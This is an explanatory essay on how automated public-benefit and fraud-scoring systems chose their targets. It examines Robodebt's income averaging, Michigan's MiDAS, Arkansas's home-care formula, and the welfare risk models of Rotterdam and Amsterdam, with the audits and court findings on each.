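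The successful project produced a tool to help distribute products to the company's stores. The failed one was meant to improve "retail productivity," which the company defined as a store's sales divided by its payroll costs. The successful project came first, so inexperience cannot explain the failure.

The researchers identify three conditions that differed between the projects. The first is clear responsibility. About ten allocation specialists, all with the same boss, decided where products went, so the developers knew whom to ask. For retail productivity, the developers faced nearly 200 store managers who reported to various finance and district managers. The second is how central the task was to the experts' work. Allocation was the specialists' main job and a better tool would help them every day, while store managers often considered the productivity ratio peripheral to running a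 store. The third is how uniform the work was. The specialists all did allocation in much the same way, but every store had its own customers and staff.

All three conditions differed between the two projects, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. The researchers also chose this pair because it illustrated the contrast especially well. Their explanation is that the developers could learn how allocation worked, but not how 200 different stores worked.

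The store managers' indifference could also mean that the ratio was a poor goal. Suppose a store sells $100,000 of clothes that cost it $50,000 and pays $20,000 in wages. Its ratio of sales to wages is 5, and it has $30,000 left. If the store cuts wages to $15,000 and sales drop to $80,000, the ratio rises to about 5.3. But the clothes now cost $40,000, so only $25,000 is left. A tool that maximized the ratio would recommend the cut. Stanford HAI's summary does not report that the tool did this, and the ratio may have served the company well enough in practice. But the example shows how a project could satisfy all three conditions and still pursue a proxy goal, since ten specialists could all care about the ratio and calculate it in the same way even if raising it left the store with less money.

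The study also complicates the argument for starting with a need. According to Stanford HAI, companies commonly hire AI developers, give them large budgets, and send them around the business to find problems that AI could solve. If the fashion company worked this way, both projects began with the technology, and one of them still found a group of people with a problem they wanted solved. As in the intensive care workshops, a team can start with a capability and do well if it is free to choose which need to address.

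Karunakaran recommends that managers appoint go-betweens, shrink stalled projects, and require experts to answer developers' questions promptly. The productivity team, for example, might have concentrated on the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. The developers would have had fewer people to consult and stores that were perhaps more alike, but the project would still have used the same ratio. The researchers also advise developers to find out early whether the task is central to the work of the people they are consulting, which is more useful for checking the goal. Developers could also have asked the store managers who called the ratio peripheral what they would rather improve.

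## Automated benefit decisions: what courts and inquiries found

Courts and public inquiries can obtain emails and draft proposals that officials wrote before anyone knew how a project would turn out. These are better evidence of what planners decided first than survey respondents' memories. Courts or inquiries have examined three automated benefit systems. Australia used Robodebt to demand repayment of benefits, Michigan used MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and Arkansas used a formula to set hours of home care. All three systems applied fixed rules and did not need machine learning. The record is much fuller for Australia than for the two American states.

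### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the law reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only what each employer paid a person over a period, which can be as long as the whole financial year. From about July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government spread this income evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

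Suppose a single person with no children earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 in all. (Sums for Australia are in Australian dollars.) The person then loses the job, claims the unemployment benefit Newstart from January to June, and correctly reports no earnings. According to YourLifeChoices, Newstart in September 2017 was $538.80 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, which reduces the benefit by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = $522.60 a fortnight.

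| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages counted per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $538.80 | $16.20 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,004.40 | $210.60 |

The person claimed lawfully but now appears to owe $6,793.80. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $7,473.18, which is more than the person received in benefits. Averaging also lowers the wages counted from July to December, but this does not help the person, who claimed nothing in those months. If the employer had recorded the correct dates of the job, the calculation would have produced no debt.

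Deanna Amato's case was similar. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that she earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012, started full-time study in February and became eligible for a student benefit on March 21. She had received $2,882.20 in benefits by the end of June. Five years later, the department wrote to an address she had left in 2014, got no reply, and averaged her wages over the whole year. It then claimed she owed $2,754. A recalculation found she had been overpaid by $1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

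Few people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed benefit records for the royal commission that investigated Robodebt, reported in The Conversation that income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of young people who had earnings while on youth payments, about 5% of people on Newstart, and between 5% and 10% of people on parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. A computer can calculate an average perfectly, so *r* is 1 in the *r* × *v* model. The usefulness of the result therefore depends entirely on *v*, which in this case is how closely a gap between averaged and reported income corresponds to a real overpayment.

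Australian agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but experienced staff first sought details from the recipient and the employer, and averaged only when they could not get them. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the royal commission's overview, reports about 20,000 of these manual reviews a year. The proxy did far more harm under Robodebt, when the department averaged by default and treated the result as proof of a debt. Recipients had to disprove it, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

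### The backlog, the savings and the law

Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began discussing the idea in early 2014 while looking for ways to simplify their checks. Emails published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show that they had more data than they could use. In April a director noted that one year's tax file contained "tens of thousands of high risk cases." At an October meeting about possible budget measures, officials discussed "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete." Ten days later, staff had counted 866,857 unexamined matches from three financial years. In November a senior manager estimated that the savings over four years would "likely approach $1b." A draft proposal in December was to review all 866,857 cases, but it still had a row of x's in place of the savings figure.

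In that sequence, the dataset and method came before the savings figure, but the officials were already working for a government that wanted savings. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the coalition that won the 2013 election had listed budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. In January 2015, a new minister for social services said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat." That year's budget included measures that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

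Robodebt looks mainly savings-first, although the existing data shaped how the department tried to achieve the savings. In 2014, the department's lawyers were concerned about accuracy and advised that letters should mention a possible debt without giving an amount. The director objected that this "would appear to defeat the purpose." If the purpose had been to find out who had been overpaid, a letter asking for information would have served it well. The royal commission also found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the predicted savings.

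The savings estimate was doubtful. The royal commission pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the manual reviews had probably already found most of the money overpaid in those years. In November 2014, staff applied averaging to a set of cases from 2010-11 and calculated an overpayment in 94% of them. The test assumed that averaged income was correct, much as testing a model against its own labels assumes the labels are right, so an official could easily have mistaken the result for a success. Another planning document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

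The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, spotted the problem quickly. On November 7, 2014, a week after a colleague asked for advice, a policy officer replied that the law required fortnightly assessment and that debts calculated by averaging could be wrong. In December a department lawyer gave similar advice in one sentence. A February 2015 briefing for ministers said the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed.

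In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that a senior manager at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled the policy department while that proposal was being prepared. It also found that in 2017 a deputy secretary at the policy department had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

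Officials could also have expected from the 2015 pilots that the automated system would average most people's incomes without hearing from them, because only about 40% of people had made contact. The department still launched the full online system in September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens with users. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

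A need-first team would probably have rejected averaging as proof of a debt. A better target was the person's actual pay in each fortnight, which the department had legal powers to get from employers. But the department had enough staff to check only about 30,000 cases a year this way, so the team would have had to review fewer cases and promise smaller savings. The people in charge of Robodebt went ahead despite having been told that averaging did not match what the law required. A clearer statement of the need would have made little difference unless someone who cared about it had the power to stop the project.

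An earlier discussion of the need might still have helped. Two officials at the policy department told the anti-corruption commission that they had thought the proposal was laughable or so bad it made them want to swear, but they did not tell the other department at the time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that new programs focus on recipients and that agencies test them accordingly. It also recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to budget proposals, which would make objections harder to hide.

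The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was an unlawful basis for Amato's debt, as Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reported. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and had collected about $751 million. The government paid $112 million under a 2021 settlement. On June 23, 2026, the court approved another settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who paid money they did not owe can take a fixed payment of $1,750 or apply for an individual assessment.

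About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure nearly equals the unlawful debts plus the two settlements, so it appears to include money that people never owed. Even if those debts are not counted as a cost, the program failed to save money, because the government gave them up and also paid compensation.

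### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's auditor estimated that mistakes and missed fraud at the state's unemployment office had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In October 2013, the state launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). These aims suggest that the state set out to address its losses rather than to find a use for a piece of software.

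MiDAS looked for conflicts in the records, such as a difference between the earnings that a claimant and an employer had reported. When it found one, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could automatically issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply within ten days. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount.

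This process treated a mismatch as a wrong payment, although the employer might have made the mistake. It then treated the wrong payment as fraud, although fraud depends on what the claimant intended. Someone who had found a job and stopped checking an old benefits account could fail to answer without being dishonest. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had made matters worse by imposing large fines automatically.

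Reports often give the system an error rate of 93%, a figure from a state review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made without staff involvement. Another 30,000 accusations from the same period still awaited review in late 2016, according to a news report quoted by Boing Boing (2016). A separate figure of 92% comes from appeals, where officials upheld only 8% of fraud findings (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People who know they are innocent may be more likely to appeal, so the appeals figure could overstate the error rate for everyone accused. However, the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, which kept some from appealing in time.

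Both percentages describe only the people MiDAS accused, so they do not measure how much fraud it missed. A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still have been overpaid by mistake. Even so, a 93% error rate among fraud findings is strong evidence that the system's target did not match the need to identify fraud.

The Ford School reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The state seized wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2022). After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could receive damages, the state agreed to pay $20 million, though Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused would be eligible. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

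A savings motive could explain why nobody corrected the system sooner. Boing Boing's source also reported that the fines had built up in a fund that the legislature then used to balance the state budget. If managers judged MiDAS by the revenue it brought in, false accusations would have made it look more successful. This use of the money does not prove that planners meant to collect fines from innocent people.

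With need-first scoping, the agency would probably have kept the matching but treated a mismatch as a reason to ask questions. If it had stated that it needed to tell deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, it would have had to look for evidence of intent before issuing a penalty. Checking even 100 of the automatic findings by hand would have revealed an error rate close to 93%. The agency could have done some checking, since it later required employees to review fraud findings before issuing them.

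Removing all checks would not have met the need either. A state audit reported by Bridge Michigan found that the same agency made at least $3.9 billion in improper payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, about a tenth of what it paid out at the height of the crisis.

### Arkansas: an eligibility tool that began to set hours

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to pay for attendants who help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state introduced a standard assessment called ArPath in 2013 and used it only to determine eligibility.

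In January 2016 the state combined two home-care programs and started using ArPath to set hours as well. A formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, used the assessment answers to sort people into groups expected to need similar amounts of care. Each person's group determined their hours.

This is the closest of the three cases to technology-first scoping, since the state repurposed an assessment it already had. But the federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the combined program on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours. There is a good argument for such a tool, since two nurses may award different hours to people with the same disability, and someone who receives less may find it hard to challenge a nurse's judgment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when returning to nurses' discretion came up during a court case, a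 federal official wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology."

The formula could use only what the assessment recorded. In a 2018 article for The Verge, Colin Lecher described an assessor who noted that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. The answer was literally true but a poor guide to how much help the person needed. A nurse who could adjust the hours might have corrected for it, but the new system did not allow that. Lecher also reported that errors in the software had affected people with cerebral palsy.

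The state reduced care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, according to a court order published by Leagle. He and others sued, alleging that the switch to the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula because it had not given adequate public notice of a change that affected about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The judge held the department in contempt the following week after it tried to reinstate the formula with an emergency rule, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

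That ruling concerned how the state had adopted the formula and did not decide whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. Legislators later approved a properly adopted rule that kept the same formula, and therefore the same target, although the chairman of their subcommittee said it was "not the system we want," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The evidence that the target differed from the need is therefore weaker than in Australia or Michigan. A 43% cut does not by itself prove that the new hours were too few, because some nurses may have awarded too many. Disabled recipients' testimony that their care had become inadequate is better evidence, though people whose hours had not changed had little reason to testify. The state could have settled the question by recording how often people missed meals, washing or medicines under each method.

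A need-first project would probably have run a test like this before changing anyone's hours. Given the federal requirement, it might still have used a standard assessment, but with different groupings or a written procedure for cases the questions did not fit. Need-first scoping could therefore have improved the result, though the state's choice of method would still have been limited. A department official later said the department was considering more flexibility in a replacement system, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

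### What fixed rules can show about trained models

An agency that uses a trained model can repeat the errors in these systems, because it still has to choose what to calculate and what to do with the result. Michigan could have replaced its matching rules with an accurate predictor of mismatches and made the same false accusations. Arkansas could have trained a model to predict a person's group and still given that person too little care.

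However, these cases cannot show whether test scores lead developers toward the wrong target, as the theory predicts for machine learning, because nobody chose income averaging for its performance on held-out data. The systems also did not need to learn from past decisions, so they are poor evidence of how a model learns bias from its labels.

A flaw is also easier to find in a fixed rule than in a trained model. The Australian policy officer could see from a description of the method what was wrong with averaging. If the department had trained a model on past reviews, the officer would have had to ask how staff chose those cases and what they counted as a debt. Courts face the same difficulty when they examine trained fraud-risk models.

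A trained model might have done less harm in Australia if staff had used it to investigate the most likely debts first. Years of completed manual reviews were available to train a model to predict which discrepancies were likely to be real debts. Its predictions would have been less reliable for ordinary cases, because reviewers had concentrated on the largest discrepancies, but a list of cases to investigate would have been safer than automatic demands for money.

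### Systems that nobody investigates

Because inquiries mostly examine failures, their reports cannot show how often each kind of scoping leads to failure. Suppose they examine 12 failed benefit systems and find that 10 were savings-first and 2 were need-first. If there were 100 systems of each kind, the savings-first systems failed five times as often. But if there were 500 savings-first systems and 100 need-first ones, both kinds failed 2% of the time.

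An inquiry's purpose also affects what it finds. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly, so it studied who knew about the legal advice and who concealed it. The judge in Arkansas had to decide whether the state had given proper notice. People with these tasks have little reason to look for a better target for the system or work out what another team would have built with the same data.

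In Australia's older manual reviews, staff used similar tax records and sometimes averaged incomes, yet the anti-corruption commission reports few known overestimates and few, if any, complaints. This suggests that having the dataset first did not by itself cause the later program's harm. That program also had a savings target, far more cases and much less investigation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

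A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a system works. In a practice called income apportionment, the same agency spread a person's earnings across two or more benefit fortnights if it was unclear when they had earned the money. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*, it did this in situations where the law did not permit it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman distinguishes the practice from Robodebt's averaging and says that the agencies reported the problem to its office only in February 2023, more than two years after the law had changed. They had paused about 13,000 debt reviews while they sought legal advice. Before then, a researcher could have counted this system as a success to compare with Robodebt. A fair comparison would require checking a random sample of decisions from the apparent successes as well as the known failures.

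## Welfare fraud scoring: model audits and a live pilot

The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained models on past investigations to help choose whose welfare benefits to check. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas formula, these models needed labels, which the cities had only for people they had already investigated. Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam stated its goals, tested its model on old applications, and dropped it after a few months of live use. Journalists obtained both models and enough documents to compare what each city wanted with what its model predicted.

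### Rotterdam's label

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 the city hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a system to find recipients who were not entitled to them. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the plan was to do this "through a truly data-driven approach" and that the national government was experimenting with similar methods at the time. The choice of method and the wish to catch wrongdoing seem to have come at the same time, so the project was not purely technology-first.

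The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, in an average year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had picked them at random, after anonymous tips, or through yearly checks on a category of people, such as all the men in one zip code, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a Lighthouse and WIRED investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. About half of the people in the data were labeled "yes fraud." Among people the city had picked at random, only about 21% had broken a rule.

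This mixture can teach a model a false pattern. Suppose neighbors' tips uncover violations more often than random checks do, and most women in the data came from tips while most men came from random checks. A model would then give women higher scores even if women and men broke the rules equally often. Rotterdam declined to detail how it selected the people in the data, so outsiders cannot tell how much this happened.

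The data included only 52 people under 27, though about 880 would have matched their share of the city's welfare recipients. Age was nevertheless the most important feature in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

Unlike the imaginary benefits office, Rotterdam had checked a group of people at random. It could have tested the model on that group alone to see how well the scores would work on ordinary recipients. An internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 of every 100 people, a model that does 50% better finds one in about 32 of every 100 people it selects, and investigations of the other 68 find nothing. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 review by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older ways of working.

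### Rebuilding the model

Rotterdam gave Lighthouse and WIRED the code and, after long negotiations, the model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. This let the journalists run the model and see what changed a person's score.

The journalists used two tests. The first compared the real people in the data, for example by counting how many parents and non-parents fell in the top 10% of scores. The second changed a single characteristic. For gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Because nothing else differed, any gap in scores between the copies came from the gender feature.

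Both tests matter because they can give different results. Parents appeared in the top group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, people with one child appeared there 1.09 times as often as expected. Most of the difference therefore came from other features that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the top group. When they changed all the features that measured Dutch skills, people who struggled with the language were 2.22 times as likely to reach it as proficient speakers.

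Some of the features were weak measurements. Of the 315 features, 54 came from caseworkers' personal judgments. One feature recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise for a person's motivation had the same effect on the score as a complaint about it. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score.

These tests show which characteristics raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the journalists could not check whether investigators had found more violations among, say, parents. Even a difference in the records would be hard to interpret, because past investigators may have looked harder at some groups. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of features four times before it stopped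 using the model in 2021.

### Honest mistakes and fraud

Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered both accidental and deliberate violations. The city acknowledges that many violations occur because recipients must immediately report small changes in their living situation or finances, through a process that many of them do not understand. People who misread a form have little in common with people who hide a second income, so a model trained to find a pattern shared by both groups may predict neither very well.

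The city has a partial answer to this criticism. In Tweede Kamer (2021), a written reply to the Dutch parliament, the government relayed Rotterdam's explanation that the model estimated the chance that something was wrong with a benefit and did not detect fraud. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to councillors, the city's executive added that the model selected people for a "re-examination," a periodic interview with an income consultant, and that most problems found there were mistakes to correct. It said that fraud investigations were separate, began with a concrete tip or signal, and used no algorithm.

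A label that combined mistakes and fraud was a reasonable match if the model was meant to predict incorrect payments. But the city had named the project "benefit fraud analytics," and the consequences could be severe. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds. Some investigations included home visits. Rotterdam also told Lighthouse that it wanted to stop people from receiving too much or too little for too long, but a label that recorded violations did not obviously cover people who received too little.

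The action that follows a score can also change which features are acceptable. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the advice of a committee that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, convened on the Rotterdam case. The committee distinguished re-examinations that treat people as suspects from those that help them correct their paperwork. It would allow more profiling for re-examinations that actually help, because singling out a group for assistance does less damage than singling it out for suspicion. The committee noted that an invitation to a re-examination can feel like an accusation even though it formally is not one, and it based its stricter advice on the assumption that the interviews worked more like inspections than like a service.

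In September 2023 the city said it had paused work on a replacement model, and councillors quoted a newspaper report that the city had canceled it.

### Other European systems

Rotterdam was unusual mainly in how much it disclosed. The Dutch student finance agency also scored students for fraud, from 2011 to 2023, but the features its system used were still unknown in September 2023. Van Schie and colleagues cite a report by a group of lawyers that 97% of 397 clients accused of this fraud had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused, and without knowing the features, outsiders could not easily investigate further.

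France's benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. As of June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against people with low incomes or disabilities. A legal challenge can force an agency to explain a model, but only after the agency has chosen a target and begun scoring people.

### Amsterdam's aims for Smart Check

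Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city had sent officials to every applicant's home until 2007 and had also used a crude scorecard with points for education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender. More than half of its investigations of new applications found no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon people to city hall or visit them unannounced, and payments might be delayed.

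The city mainly wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Savings were part of the plan, but the published accounts do not suggest that the city started from a sum it had to recover.

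These aims were more specific than Rotterdam's, and they took account of the harm an investigation can do to an innocent person. It is less clear whether they make Smart Check a need-first project. City staff first presented the plan to claimants' representatives in the fall of 2021, two years after design work began, and by then the plan was already to build a scoring model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems.

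### From "incorrect" to "investigation-worthy"

Smart Check was designed to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy." It was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers, who read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

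The label "investigation-worthy" also differed from the city's aim. The city wanted to reject a higher share of the people it investigated, which depends on what an investigation finds. Whether an application deserves an investigation is a matter of judgment, and two careful officials could disagree about it. For example, an unexplained €2,000 deposit on an applicant's bank statement might turn out to be a loan from a sister. One official might call the application investigation-worthy because the deposit needed explaining, while another might not because the applicant had done nothing wrong.

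The model predicted the label from 15 features, including whether the person had applied for or received benefits before, the total value of their assets, and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, because postal codes can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that an official can see what raised or lowered a score. The official might see that having three addresses added a lot to someone's risk score, but couldn't tell from this whether staff were right to treat people with three addresses as suspicious.

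Applications with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, describes three further steps. One employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and a third made the final decision. These steps reduced the risk that someone would lose their benefits because of a high score alone, but a high score could still lead to a stressful investigation.

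### A threshold for the wrong population

More than half of the applications in the training data were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% in everyday work, because the city had taken its examples from past investigations. This difference affected what a score of 0.56 meant.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose exactly half the training applications deserved an investigation and the model's scores were accurate probabilities for that group. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve an investigation, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, gives the corrected odds of 0.096 to 1. An ordinary application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. For a real chance of 56%, the city would need a threshold of about 0.94.

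These figures are rough because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, which may be higher or lower than the share that merited investigation. The calculation also assumes that applications meriting investigation looked the same in the training data as in everyday work. Still, it would have been badly wrong to read a score of 0.56 as a 56% chance that an application merited investigation.

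### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a sensible precaution because it let the city look for errors before they could harm anyone.

The model was biased against migrants and men. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' past decisions, which few agencies do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

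The model's bias looked more serious by some measures than by others. The table applies the rates Lighthouse published for the original model to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Did not deserve an investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Share of the group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
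| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not deserve one | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Among applicants whose papers were in order, the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch applicants. Its flags were still wrong more often for Dutch applicants, because only 47% of them were labelled as deserving an investigation, compared with about 60% of non-Dutch applicants.

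The city chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that no group would bear more of the burden of needless investigations. That choice is defensible, but it can leave individuals with unequal risks of being wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 150 people in each group, it would meet the city's standard exactly. Among applicants who did not deserve a flag, however, 28% of Dutch applicants (150/530) and 37% of non-Dutch applicants (150/403) would still get one.

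All these measures also depend on the label, so a model that copied staff prejudice against non-Dutch applicants would look fairer than it was. In the city's reinvestigations, staff reviewed each flagged case again, but they were still judging whether it deserved an investigation.

### Reweighting the examples

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training example counted. Among applications that deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve an investigation. Training penalizes mistakes on heavily weighted examples more, so the new weights weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score.

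This worked by the city's standard. The model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal testing it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly, fared worse relative to other applicants after the change. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. When groups differ in the share of cases that merit investigation, reducing one kind of inequality generally increases another.

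Reweighting also left every label unchanged. It gave less weight to the staff's judgments about some applicants without checking whether any were mistaken. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that equal results for migrants overall might hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighborhoods.

### The claimants' objections

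Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists the council's three main objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's age, among other characteristics, as a sign of risk. It objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. It was also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm disproportionate.

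The city responded by removing age and reducing the number of features. These changes addressed the complaint about discriminatory features, but not the argument that the problem was too rare to justify scoring everyone. The council had asked whether the city should build the model, but the developers mostly treated its advice as guidance on how to build it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system.

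Council members and other advocates also described different needs. They were concerned that benefits did not keep up with the cost of living and that they had to document every change in their circumstances, and they felt that officials distrusted them. A better model for choosing whom to investigate would not raise anyone's benefits, and could ease the distrust only if it led to fewer investigations.

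### The 2023 pilot

The city then ran a live pilot of the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reports that investigations went up, although the city had meant to reduce them. Investigations were about as likely to uncover a problem as under the old process.

The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children than those without, a comparison the city had not made.

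The low threshold probably explains much of the rise in investigations, and Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed that by choosing a higher one. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 of the 800 women were wrongly flagged, and that gap could easily arise by chance. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women. The city could not tell with confidence whether the model was discriminating.

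Sources disagree about how much humans checked. MIT Technology Review reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the manual process. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee checked the applications the model had flagged, which may explain the disagreement. That check could identify wrongful flags, but it could not show how many people caseworkers would have flagged on their own. The city could have found this out by randomly assigning some applications to the model and others to caseworkers.

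### Two accounts of the results

The city's account on its research page is more favorable. The city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, the number of wrongful flags fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It calls the results positive on the metrics it had chosen.

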